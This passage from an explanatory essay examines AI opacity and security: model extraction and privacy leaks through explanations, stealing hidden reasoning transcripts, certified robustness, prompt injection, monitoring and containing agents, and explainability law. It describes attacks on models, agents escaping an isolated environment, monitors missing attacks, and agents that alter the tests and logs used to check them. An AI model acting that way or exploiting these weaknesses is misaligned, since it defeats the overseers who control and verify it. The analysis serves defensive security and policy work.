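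*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, describes similar results for statements of the "€10,000 more" kind. Each statement shows an attacker a point close to where the decision changes. In one study, about 1,000 queries produced a copy of an income model that agreed with the original about 93% of the time. A fraudster with a copy of a bank's model can test forged applications on it without the bank noticing.

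An attacker can often copy a model from its outputs alone, so explanations mostly make copying easier. How much this matters depends on how many queries the attacker would need without them. In one study, gradients reduced the queries needed to copy an image network from 20 million to 2.5 million, which is still a lot to send unnoticed.

### Learning whose data the model used

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested whether explanations reveal who was in the training data. Being in the data can itself be sensitive, for example if everyone in it was a hospital patient. The attacker submits a person's record to the model and measures how much the numbers in the explanation vary. Training tends to push the point where the decision changes away from the training records, so small changes to those records have little effect on the output. Low variation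 therefore suggests that the person was in the data.

The attack worked on shopping records and Texas hospital stays, which have hundreds or thousands of features per person. It was ineffective on images and did no better than guessing on two datasets with far fewer features. Explanations also added nothing when the attacker already had better information, such as the size of the model's error on each record. They help the attacker more if a service otherwise gives only a yes-or-no answer.

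LIME and SmoothGrad revealed nothing useful in these tests. Shokri and colleagues think this is because both methods rely on artificial inputs unlike the training data, which they consider a flaw. Slack and colleagues exploited this same reliance to fool LIME, so using such inputs may both protect privacy and make a tool easy to deceive.

Some explanations show the training records that most influenced a decision, which is much riskier. When the researchers asked for the five most influential records, a training record appeared in its own explanation 21% of the time for census data, 24% for pictures of dogs and fish, and 63% for diabetic hospital patients. For patients under ten, who made up 0.2% of the hospital data, the figure was 100%. Unusual records tend to have more influence on training, so minorities were often more exposed, although Black people in the census data were less exposed,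 at 16%. These tests used simple models with about 2,000 training records each.

An explanation can also leak the data of the person it is about. Suppose a bank's model is a weighted sum that gives 2 points per €1,000 of income, and the average applicant earns €40,000. Someone who intercepts a report listing "income: −20 points" can calculate that the applicant earns €30,000, because 2 × (30 − 40) = −20. Oksuz and colleagues cite attacks of this kind on Shapley explanations from Google, Microsoft and IBM services. Protecting the training data doesn't prevent this, because the applicant's data was never part of it.

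According to one review, no type of explanation is always unsafe. The risk depends on what information the explanation contains, who gets it and what they already know. In one of the studies reviewed, clipping, masking and adding noise to explanations reduced leaks about which records were in the training data by 46.5% to 95%, with an average loss in usefulness of at most 3.3%. Those defences might not prevent someone from copying the model.

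### Why AI companies hide reasoning transcripts

The evidence on these attacks comes mostly from tables of personal data and small image models. Oksuz and colleagues say that researchers have barely studied privacy attacks through the explanations of language models. The closest parallel is the use of reasoning transcripts to copy a model by distillation, which means training a "student" model on a stronger model's output. Zhang (2026) says in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* that students learn much more from step-by-step reasoning than from final answers alone.

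Leading companies therefore show customers only a summary of the model's reasoning. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that the summary is a small fraction of the original's length, and that a cheaper, less capable model typically writes it.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) presents protecting exact transcripts as a safety measure, because copying can spread hacking skills. O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that the company's new methods cut the data that copiers harvested by around 90% to 99%.

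Hidden transcripts can also contain secrets. *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract of the study on stealing them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sent customers encrypted transcripts, and the researchers found they could get a weaker model from the same company to reveal the contents. They decoded 315,320 blocks of reasoning that developers had posted publicly without knowing what was in them. These contained 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords or access keys. Some transcripts also contained hazardous information that the model had refused to give in its visible answer.

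Hiding transcripts disadvantages honest customers. O'Shei objects that they pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an agent is going wrong, ideally before it does something destructive. A summary written by another model is weaker evidence of such problems.

Copiers may also need a model's original reasoning less than investigators do, because they only need reasoning that works as training material, while investigators need to know what the model actually wrote. Zhang trained a model to invent detailed reasoning from a stronger model's answers and summaries, and student models trained on this invented reasoning improved substantially. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) cautions that this improvement doesn't show that anyone recovered the original reasoning. Hiding transcripts still slows copiers down, since OpenAI found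 that student models did better with exact transcripts than with summaries.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

One reply to worries about leakage comes from cryptography. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in the nineteenth century that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Security engineers generally follow this principle, and Shokri and colleagues applied it by assuming that their attacker knew the model's design. If a bank's fraud checks work only because nobody has figured them out, explanations expose a weakness that was already there. Secrecy only delays attackers, because they can often copy the model from its outputs.

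Kerckhoffs's principle is a good argument against companies hiding a model so that nobody finds its flaws. It applies less well when the secret itself needs protecting. Patients' records should stay private however well the hospital designs its model, and a company can't replace its model's abilities after a leak the way it can replace a stolen key. Kerckhoffs also assumed that engineers could build a system that stays secure when the enemy understands it, and nobody knows how to do that for a large language model.

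### Inspection without publication

A developer can explain a model to an inspector without explaining it to everyone. Under the access arrangements proposed for auditors, such as secure rooms, only a few vetted people would see the details. Oksuz and colleagues recommend treating explanation reports as sensitive data, with access controls, limits on how long companies keep them and logs of who has read them. But these measures can't stop attackers who work out explanations from a model's ordinary outputs.

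Inspection also makes deception harder if the inspector chooses the methods and comparison data, selects real decisions from the company's records, and checks that the model being inspected is the one in use. Running LIME through a black-box interface that the company provides would not be enough.

Together, the arguments about deception and leakage count against some explainability rules much more than others:

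| What a rule might require | Risk of deception | Risk of leakage |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation of each decision, using a method the company chooses | High | Low if each person gets little detail |
| A public service that returns gradients or training records | Lower, but users can still misread the results | High |
| Publication of full reasoning transcripts | Moderate, because transcripts can omit what mattered | High |
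| Access to internals and real decisions for a vetted inspector | Lower | Low if the inspector is trustworthy |
| A model simple enough for people to read | Low | Depends on who can read it and whether they can fake the inputs |

The first three fail as security requirements. The first may still be worth having if courts don't treat the explanation as proof that the bank behaved well, because even a selective explanation can help an honest applicant. Neither argument greatly weakens the case for inspection, though inspection gives the applicant no explanation.

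Bordt and colleagues recommend the last option where society is unwilling to trust the company at all. Simple models have their own privacy problems. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a study in which attackers could identify members of the training data more successfully from interpretable models than from black-box ones. A bank could probably accept that risk for a credit score if it protected the model and verified applicants' incomes. No comparably simple model can write software or hold a conversation.

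## Securing a system nobody can explain

Companies that want a model to write software or handle their email have to secure something they can't read. There is a good case that they can do this, and that interpretability therefore shouldn't be a security requirement. It has three premises:

1. Security concerns what a system can do when someone attacks it.
2. People can limit what a system can do from outside, without understanding the model.
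3. People already depend safely on components whose workings nobody can explain.

If these claims are true, a system can be secure even though nobody can explain the model inside it. Interpretability could still be useful, but an assessor could accept a system without it.

The premise about what security concerns is nearly a definition, although the reasons for a system's behaviour can be evidence of what it will do next. The argument depends mostly on the premise about outside limits. For example, a simple input check was enough to protect the small network with the planted unit. The premise about opaque components is supporting evidence, and it usually depends on an analogy with medicines or employees.

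### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for about half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. They rely on clinical trials rather than an explanation of how the drug works. *The Allure of Simplicity*, a paper on opaque models in medicine, describes Alex John London's 2019 case as a consistency argument that people should judge a model by the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions. On this argument, a model's proven accuracy matters more than whether anyone can explain it.

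Explanations can even do harm in medicine. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, because a plausible theory implied that this would stop the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

The analogy with drugs works much better for safety than for security. A trial shows how a drug performs in patients like the ones who took part. Attackers search for the rare inputs that make a model fail and then use them, but nobody looks for the one person in a million whom a drug would kill and gives it to that person. Antibiotics are a closer comparison, since bacteria evolve resistance and a drug that passed its trials can stop working. However, bacteria change through random mutations, while an attacker can study a model and try out ideas on a copy.

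Test results may also carry over to real use less well for a leading AI model than for lithium, which is the same substance in a trial and in a pharmacy. The model can often distinguish a test from real use, and its developer may replace it within months.

Another difference is that regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. A model that looks for eye disease in retinal scans could go through a similar trial, because it has one task and doctors can check its answers. Nobody can run a trial of everything a general-purpose agent might do with a company's inbox and bank account. So the medical analogy supports using an opaque model for a narrow, tested task, but it supports using agents much less.

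### Models as insiders

Employers don't understand how their employees' brains work either. A bank can't inspect a cashier's brain for signs of dishonesty, so it limits how much cash each cashier handles, requires two signatures for large transfers and keeps records.

In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive applied this approach to AI in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026). He concedes that companies can't trace a model's behaviour to its weights or training data. He advises them to treat every frontier model as an insider risk, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control. He says companies should assume that a model is compromised and contain it from the start. The controls on what it can access and do should be outside the model, following the 1970s principle that a program must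 not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions.

Nadella still treats opacity as a problem. He calls readable reasoning transcripts "non-negotiable", but says companies can't depend on them because nobody knows how to make a model's outputs consistently faithful. He also wants every meaningful action to leave tamper-proof evidence that people can read, so that they can reproduce how an outcome came about without relying on the model's account.

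Dykstra explains why delegating to software differs from delegating to staff. People aren't transparent, but employers delegate to them within arrangements that took centuries to develop:

- An employer can question or discipline an employee who approves a bad payment. A model's approval makes nobody responsible unless the company has decided in advance who is.
- Meetings, sign-offs and audits suit the pace of human work, and agents can produce far more than reviewers can absorb.
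- Outsiders can steer an agent through the text it reads more cheaply than they can deceive an employee.
- Employees often say when they are unsure. A model's answers sound about equally confident whether or not they have a sound basis.

Employees also differ from one another, so a trick that fools one accountant may fail on the next, whereas a prompt that fools one copy of a model will probably work on thousands of others. This is a good reason to follow Nadella's advice not to depend on a single model for any important outcome.

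These differences don't show that companies need to explain their models, because a company can instead assign responsibility, slow an agent down and restrict whose text it reads. But these controls have to be much tighter than they would be for an employee in the same job, and the analogy with employees doesn't show that tight enough controls exist.

### A guarantee that ignores the model's internals

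Mathematicians can prove that some safeguards placed around an image classifier work. An attacker can often make a classifier give an image a completely different label by changing the image too slightly for a person to notice. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to build protection against such changes around any classifier.

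Their method makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each one, runs the classifier on all of them and outputs the most common answer. This answer can't change as long as the attacker's change to the image is smaller than a radius R:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

- σ is the standard deviation of the noise, which measures how strong it is.
- pA is the probability that the classifier gives the most common answer for a noisy copy.
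- pB is the probability that it gives the runner-up.
- Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. Since 99% of the curve lies below 2.326, Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.326, and by symmetry Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.326.

The size of the attacker's change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the pixel values, which are on a scale from 0 to 1.

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is:

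R = 0.25 · (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16

The formula doesn't include anything about the classifier's internals. An attacker who changes the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap. If the classifier answered "dog" for 99% of the old cloud, it must also answer "dog" for a good part of the new one. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst possible case, a classifier whose wrong answers all lie in exactly the direction the attacker is pushing. Even then, after a change of size d, the probability of "dog" is at least:

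Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ)

Φ turns a position on the bell curve back into a probability. For a change of size 1, that probability is Φ(2.326 − 2) ≈ 0.63, so "dog" still gets most of the votes. The probability falls to 50% only when d reaches 1.16. This holds for any classifier, even one with a backdoor, as long as the trigger changes the image by less than R.

The guarantee is very narrow. A radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one pixel by the full 255 levels of brightness, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each, in an image of about 50,000 pixels. A sticker on a road sign would usually be a much bigger change. The guarantee also covers only whether the answer stays the same, so it applies equally to a wrong answer, such as when the classifier mistakes the dog for a cat 99% of the time.

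Noise also makes the classifier less accurate. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0.

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so the user has to estimate it from a sample and accept a small chance of error. By the 3/n rule, 300 noisy copies that all get the same answer support a pA of about 0.99 with 95% confidence. With σ = 0.5, that gives the radius of 1.16. Using 100,000 copies that all get the same answer would raise it only to about 2.0.

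### What researchers can certify now

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) provides a guarantee that doesn't depend on sampling. No layer of its image classifier can enlarge the difference between two inputs, so a small change to the image can change the final scores only slightly. Such a change can't alter an answer that wins by a wide enough margin. The guarantee comes from how the network is built and doesn't require knowing what any of its units represent.

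Their largest models have 2 billion weights. On ImageNet, one of them gave a correct and guaranteed answer for 41.2% of images at a radius of about 0.14, and another did so for 22.4% at a radius of 1. The earlier model they compared it with reached 14.2% at a radius of 1. Cohen and colleagues had reached 37% at the same radius in 2019, but their guarantee was only very probably true.

Language is harder to certify than images because adding a little noise changes a pixel only slightly, but words don't vary continuously. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points this out and proposes removing random parts of the text instead, while keeping the template that the application needs.

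A written answer isn't a category either, so there is no obvious way to count votes. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) adds a component that classifies the answers, so the guarantee depends on those classifications being correct. The paper also notes that the standard method takes tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input, which is impractical for large models. It studies how much protection fewer samples would give.

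Researchers have recently extended such guarantees to more kinds of attack. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) presents the first guarantees for text generation against poisoned training data. They also cover the tools an agent calls. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) describes a jailbreak defence that needs only black-box access, so it works on closed models.

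This is still a long way from certifying a whole chatbot or agent. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) finds that certification is best suited to single components, such as the part of a model that processes images. Certifying how a model generates text and follows instructions from end to end remains difficult.

The main obstacle here is probably defining the possible attacks, rather than opacity. To prove that small changes to an image don't matter, someone only has to define "small", but nobody has a comparable definition that covers every way of rewording a malicious request.

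### Ordinary controls on a payment agent

A company can also set cruder limits on an agent that need no theorem. Suppose an agent pays suppliers, and the bank caps its spending at €2,000 a day. If an attacker takes complete control of the model and the company notices after three days, it has lost at most €6,000. This guarantee is much broader than the one from randomised smoothing because it covers every possible input. But it holds only because the bank enforces the cap, and putting the same limit in the system prompt would guarantee nothing.

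Other familiar security measures work in a similar way:

| Measure | Example for the payment agent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | It can pay existing suppliers but not add new ones | Wrong payments to real suppliers |
| Isolation | It can connect only to the inbox and the bank | Misuse of those two connections |
| Monitoring | A separate program logs every payment and flags unusual ones | Attacks that look normal, or that finish before anyone reacts |
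| Human approval | A person confirms payments over €500 | Small payments, and careless approvals |
| A way to stop it | A manager can suspend the agent in the middle of a task | Payments that have already gone through |

Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because someone who has approved 200 correct payments in a row is unlikely to study the next one closely. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) name approval fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation, as the typical problems of keeping a person in the loop. Dykstra adds that attackers can exploit approval fatigue when agents produce many small changes. Approval improves security only if the person has the evidence and time to judge a request and the authority to refuse it.

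Dykstra therefore recommends that people decide in advance which actions are reversible, which need review and which an agent may never take, rather than leaving the agent to decide while it is running.

### Why nobody can patch prompt injection like a database flaw

The hidden line of text that made the payment agent send money to the wrong account was a prompt injection, an attack that puts instructions in material the model is supposed to treat as information. Developers often compare it to SQL injection, a much older attack on databases (SQL is the language programs use to command databases).

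A website might build a database command such as "find the customer named ___" by filling in the blank with whatever a visitor types. A visitor who types a name followed by another command may get the database to run both. The website can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the name separately so that the database can't interpret anything the visitor types as a command.

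In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why this remedy doesn't work for language models. A model receives its instructions and the outside material as one sequence of text, with no built-in boundary between them, and predicts what comes next. Developers can train it to prioritize real instructions, or mark which parts of the text are data, but these methods only add a distinction that the technology itself lacks. Blocking phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" doesn't work well either, because an attacker can always reword the attack.

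*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves a related limit for defences that wrap around a model. A wrapper can't eliminate every failure if it preserves the model's usefulness and is continuous, which roughly means that it treats similar prompts similarly. The theorem doesn't apply to a filter that abruptly blocks some prompts, because such a filter isn't continuous.

Syed and colleagues cite a benchmark in which hidden instructions succeeded against a GPT-4 agent in about a quarter of cases. GPT-4 is an old model, but in their view current models still have the basic weakness of not reliably separating trusted text from untrusted text.

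David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with privileges that an attacker tricks it into using on the attacker's behalf. Engineers can usually fix a confused deputy, but David C thinks that with language models they can only reduce the risk and the damage. Engineers should plan as if the attacker had direct access to every tool the model can use. One simple rule is that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, an agent that reads emails from strangers couldn't make payments at all.

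### Is opacity to blame?

Opacity and the mixing of data with instructions are problems that can each occur without the other. Attackers used SQL injection to break into websites whose code programmers could read. David C says these attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after researchers first described them.

An opaque model can be fairly safe if the system around it keeps data and instructions separate. For example, an ordinary program could choose the supplier's account from an approved list, while the model only reads the invoice and returns the amount. A hidden line in the invoice might then change the amount, but it couldn't change which account is paid.

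The vulnerability therefore comes from mixing instructions with other text, but opacity makes it much harder to fix. A programmer can read a parameterised query and confirm that no input will ever run as a command. A developer who trains a model to ignore instructions in emails can't confirm that this works for every wording, because nobody fully understands how the model distinguishes instructions from other text. Better interpretability might let developers find and control this mechanism.

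Some cases would remain unclear even with a complete explanation of the model. If the owner tells the agent to "do whatever my accountant asks", the agent has to follow instructions in an email, and the explanation wouldn't show which of the accountant's requests were genuine.

### Where outside limits give way

Containment has already failed in practice. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be isolated. A better test environment might have held, so the failure doesn't refute the claim that outside limits can work. But this environment belonged to a leading AI developer, and hundreds of agents were looking for ways around its rules. A company that relies on containment has to plan for a persistent attacker who is already inside, which is much harder than preventing mistakes. Nadella acknowledges that more advanced models will need more advanced containment,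 for which the industry still has to develop standards.

Monitors may be opaque too. An ordinary program can enforce a spending limit, but deciding whether a code change is malicious takes judgment, and often only another model can read the code fast enough. Nadella warns that a company can end up with "nested black boxes", in which one opaque model monitors another.

A second monitor helps only to the extent that it catches attacks the first one misses. Two monitors that each miss 5% of attacks will together miss 0.25% if their errors are independent, but still 5% if they miss the same attacks. Dykstra notes that two models with the same prompts, tools, data sources and incentives are not meaningfully independent. A different kind of check would be better, such as software tests that the agent did not write and can't change. A probe on the model's internal activity could also help, because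 it doesn't rely on what the model writes. Interpretability is therefore useful as one control among several, but it isn't a requirement.

The most serious problem is that outside limits become less useful as agents gain authority. A €2,000 limit works well for an agent that pays small invoices, but an agent that manages all of a company's money needs a limit too high to offer much protection. An agent that defends a network must be able to block traffic and revoke credentials within seconds, and an attacker who steers it could use those powers to shut the company down. Suspending the agent during an attack might leave the network undefended.

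A company can isolate a coding agent while it writes a program, but the program may later run on other machines with far greater permissions. The agent may also be able to change the tests and logs that people use to check its work. Unlike the model's weights, the code is readable, but agents may produce it faster than reviewers can read it.

Dykstra suggests that an agent's authority should shrink when the evidence behind its actions weakens. David C goes further and says that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. A company can follow this advice without any progress in interpretability, but it loses the work the agent would have done.

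## What laws and standards require, and whether an explainability rule would work

Companies can limit what their AI agents do, but limits cost money, and some companies won't set them unless they have to. Governments could require such limits, or they could require companies to explain their models. Several existing laws that seem to require explanations mostly require records, instructions and human supervision, which a company can supply even for a model nobody understands.

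### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed most of them because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

Five articles of the EU AI Act come closest to requiring explainability: Article 12 on logs, Article 13 on information for users, Article 14 on human oversight, Article 73 on incidents and Article 86 on explanations. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces them with their new dates.

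| Article | What the company must do | Start date | What the duty concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Build in automatic logs | December 2027 or August 2028 | Records of the system's operation |
| 13 | Supply instructions, and make the output interpretable for users | December 2027 or August 2028 | Mostly information about the system |
| 14 | Make the system easy to supervise, override and stop | December 2027 or August 2028 | The output and the controls |
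| 73 | Report and investigate serious incidents | August 2026 | What happened, and its causes |
| 86 | Explain the AI's role and the main elements of a decision | August 2026 | The decision about a person |

The 2027 date applies to stand-alone uses, which, according to the National Law Review, include credit assessment. The 2028 date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

None of these articles requires anyone to understand what happens inside the model. Article 13 comes closest, but a loan officer who knows what "72% likely to repay" means and how often it is wrong can interpret it without knowing why the model gave this applicant that score. Developers only have to supply information that helps explain an output "where applicable", and the developer of an opaque model could argue that it has none. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing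 a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the tools available.

Lawmakers were more ambitious in the preamble, where *Recital 72* gives opacity and complexity as reasons for these duties. They wanted users to be able to understand how a system works, but a recital only states a law's purpose. A recital in the 2026 amendments lists "a lack of transparency" among the risks inherent to AI, separately from attacks by outsiders, much as TC260 does with a lack of explainability.

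The articles on logs and incidents are more useful to investigators. The Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, which would help an investigator who arrives two months after an incident. But Article 12 sets minimum contents for these logs only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls can miss failures in how people and AI work together. For example, the logs may not show that nobody knew who was supposed to check the result.

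Under Article 73, a developer normally has up to 15 days to report a serious incident, but only 10 if someone has died and two if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. It must report once a link between the system and the harm is reasonably likely, so it can't wait until it has explained the model. While investigating, it must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause, which helps preserve the option of replaying the incident.

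It is unclear whether anyone can use Articles 73 and 86 yet. Both apply only to high-risk systems, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the rules defining "high-risk" are among those postponed. Systems already on the market when the high-risk duties start also won't have to meet them unless their design changes significantly.

### General-purpose models and South Korea

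Chatbots and the models behind them mostly come under separate EU rules for general-purpose AI, which have applied since August 2025. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published by the Commission in July 2025. Developers who use the code commit to documenting how they built and trained a model. Those with the most capable models also commit to testing them, protecting the weights from theft and reporting serious incidents. The code does not require developers to understand how a model produces its outputs, though it mentions transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as an example of an emerging safeguard.

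Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, operators of "high-impact" AI, which includes loan screening, must have a plan for explaining the system's final results and the main criteria behind them, along with an overview of the training data. Explaining the main criteria means explaining part of how the model works, but operators have to do this only as far as is technically feasible. A company could therefore reduce its obligations by choosing a more opaque model, unless regulators judge feasibility before it makes that choice.

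### The refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet suggested that the customer couldn't afford it. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in this case, C-203/22, on what the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to know about automated decisions.

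The court held that the customer could ask for the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their personal data. The company can't meet this requirement by sending a complicated formula or a detailed description of every step. It might do so by saying how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

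The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible explanation that has nothing to do with the decision. But the explanation the court suggested doesn't require examining the model's internals. A bank can enter a higher income, run the model again and report what changes, although it can still choose which changes to report. The ruling leaves open what a company must do if it can't work out the principles its own model applied.

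For now, this ruling gives people a firmer right than Article 86, which applies only where EU law doesn't already provide one. But the GDPR right is narrower because it covers only decisions made by automated means, while Article 86 also covers cases where a bank employee relies on an AI system's output to refuse a loan.

### What security standards ask for

Security standards describe explainability as helpful but don't require developers to remove opacity. They probably would if security specialists considered opacity a vulnerability in its own right.

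The British government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. It separates requirements, marked "shall", from recommendations, marked "should". Companies shall assess threats, test systems before release and log what systems and users do. Explainability comes under human responsibility, where the code says developers should make outputs easy for people to assess, for example by making them explainable or justifiable. The code also says companies should monitor a system's internal states, which could include using probes, where they think this would help them address threats.

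The European standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification in 2025 and then into a European standard, EN 304 223, which has the same 13 principles. In 2023, British and American cyber agencies, with partners in other countries, issued guidelines that treat explainability as one factor in choosing a model and note that a simpler, more transparent model may have advantages.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires protection against poisoned training data, tampered models and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The Omnibus added a provision that treats a high-risk system as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act (Kowalski, *AI Act*, 2026). That act covers digital products in general, and its requirements include fixing known vulnerabilities, controlling access and supplying updates, all of which a company can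 do with a model it can't explain.

So these documents assume that a system can be secured even if nobody can explain the model. They are weaker evidence that explanations wouldn't help, because a standards body can only require what an assessor can check.

### How bank supervisors treat opaque models

Supervisors have overseen banks' models for decades, since long before those models used deep learning. They use the term "model risk" for the danger that a bank could lose money because a model is wrong or misused.

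*Managing explanations* (2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute, which supports financial supervisors worldwide, found that only a few national authorities had issued specific guidance on model risk. Many of these guidelines don't mention explainability, but they imply it by requiring models to be documented, validated and independently reviewed. Banks would struggle to meet those requirements with complex AI models, especially models from outside suppliers, and explanation tools offer only limited help.

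The institute's paper would still let banks use models with limited explainability if the models perform better and the banks introduce adequate safeguards. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold against losses, supervisors could allow only certain uses or set an output floor. The international Basel III rules set this floor at 72.5% for a bank's models taken together. If the standard formula requires €100 million, the bank's own models can't reduce the requirement below €72.5 million. Calculating the floor doesn't require understanding the models, and the floor limits the damage from planted flaws as well as honest mistakes.

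American regulators have since loosened their guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies in April, replaced guidance from 2011. Supervisors won't criticize a bank solely for not following it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. According to the guidance, examining a model's theoretical basis may be important for some models, while "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical for others.

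The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. Banks must still manage these tools under their general risk rules, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out, but they get the least specific guidance for the most opaque models.

American supervisors put more weight on comparing a model's predictions with what happens later. This works well for approved loans, but a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. If a model wrongly rejects everyone in a particular trade, the repayment figures won't show it. Someone has to examine the refusals. (US law separately requires lenders to tell refused applicants the main reasons.)

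China already has explicit explainability requirements for banks and insurers. *Interpretability Risks of AI Models in Digital Finance Scenarios* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) cites 2022 guidance that these firms should ensure their models are explainable and auditable, and a 2024 measure that requires them to review explainability before using a model. The researchers want lawmakers to go further by requiring banks to assess explainability, report regularly to regulators and give customers reasons they can challenge. Their proposal would put explainability ahead of accuracy in consumer credit but allow models that predict asset prices to remain partly opaque.

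They also make a security argument. They describe a fraudster who submits invented borrowers until the model approves one, and argue that a bank will struggle to notice this if it can't explain its model's decisions. An explanation might reveal which pattern the fraudster had found. But the bank could also check applicants' identities and look for bursts of similar applications. Sending each invented borrower a detailed explanation would speed up the fraudster's search.

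Their own evidence also shows how hard it would be to write the technical standard they want. In one study they cite, the attribution tool SHAP ranked a company's debt-to-income ratio as the main reason for refusing a loan, while LIME put more weight on the company's age. When researchers grouped borrowers by their explanations, the two tools' groupings matched only moderately, with agreement scores of about 0.5 to 0.65. A regulator could require every bank to use the same tool, which would make explanations more consistent without making them more accurate. Banks would also have to produce new explanations often, because retraining a model can make its old ones invalid, as Zhang and colleagues note.

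### Five possible rules

A government that wanted to do more about opacity could choose from at least five kinds of rule.

| Rule | What it could catch | Main cost | How a company could comply only on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only interpretable models in high-stakes uses | Unfair or planted rules that a reader can see | Tasks that simple models can't do | Feed a simple formula with scores from an opaque model |
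| Explanations on request | Wrong personal data and some unfair decisions | Staff time, and new checks after retraining | Choose the most convenient explanation |
| Logs and inspector access | Causes of incidents, and patterns across many decisions | Storage, privacy risks and skilled inspectors | Keep logs that lack the important details |
| Compensating controls | Harm above a set limit, whatever its cause | Slower and less useful systems | Set the limits too high |
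| An assessment of understanding | Managers who don't understand what they are approving | Experts' time before each release | Rehearse the answers |

### Requiring simple models

The best-known case for simple models is Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Rudin argued that an explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful, because a completely faithful one would always give the same answer as the model, and people could use it instead. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and nobody knows which cases those are.

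Rudin also argued that simple models are not usually less accurate than complex ones when the data consists of meaningful variables such as age or income. In one example, using data from Florida, a short list of rules was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant can see that the list uses sex and object to that.

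Rudin proposed banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The stricter rule would also help security, because planted behaviour is easy to spot in a model that people can read.

The outcome depends on who looks for a simple alternative to an opaque model. A company that wants to sell the opaque model can make a poor attempt at a simple one and report that it didn't work. If privacy rules allow it, regulators could avoid this by giving independent teams the same data to build a simple model.

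Zhang and colleagues' proposal for consumer credit is stricter, because it accepts some loss of accuracy. If a simple model is one percentage point less accurate, a bank that handles 100,000 applications will make 1,000 more wrong decisions. That loss may be acceptable if customers can get many of those errors corrected, which they can't easily do with a model nobody can interpret.

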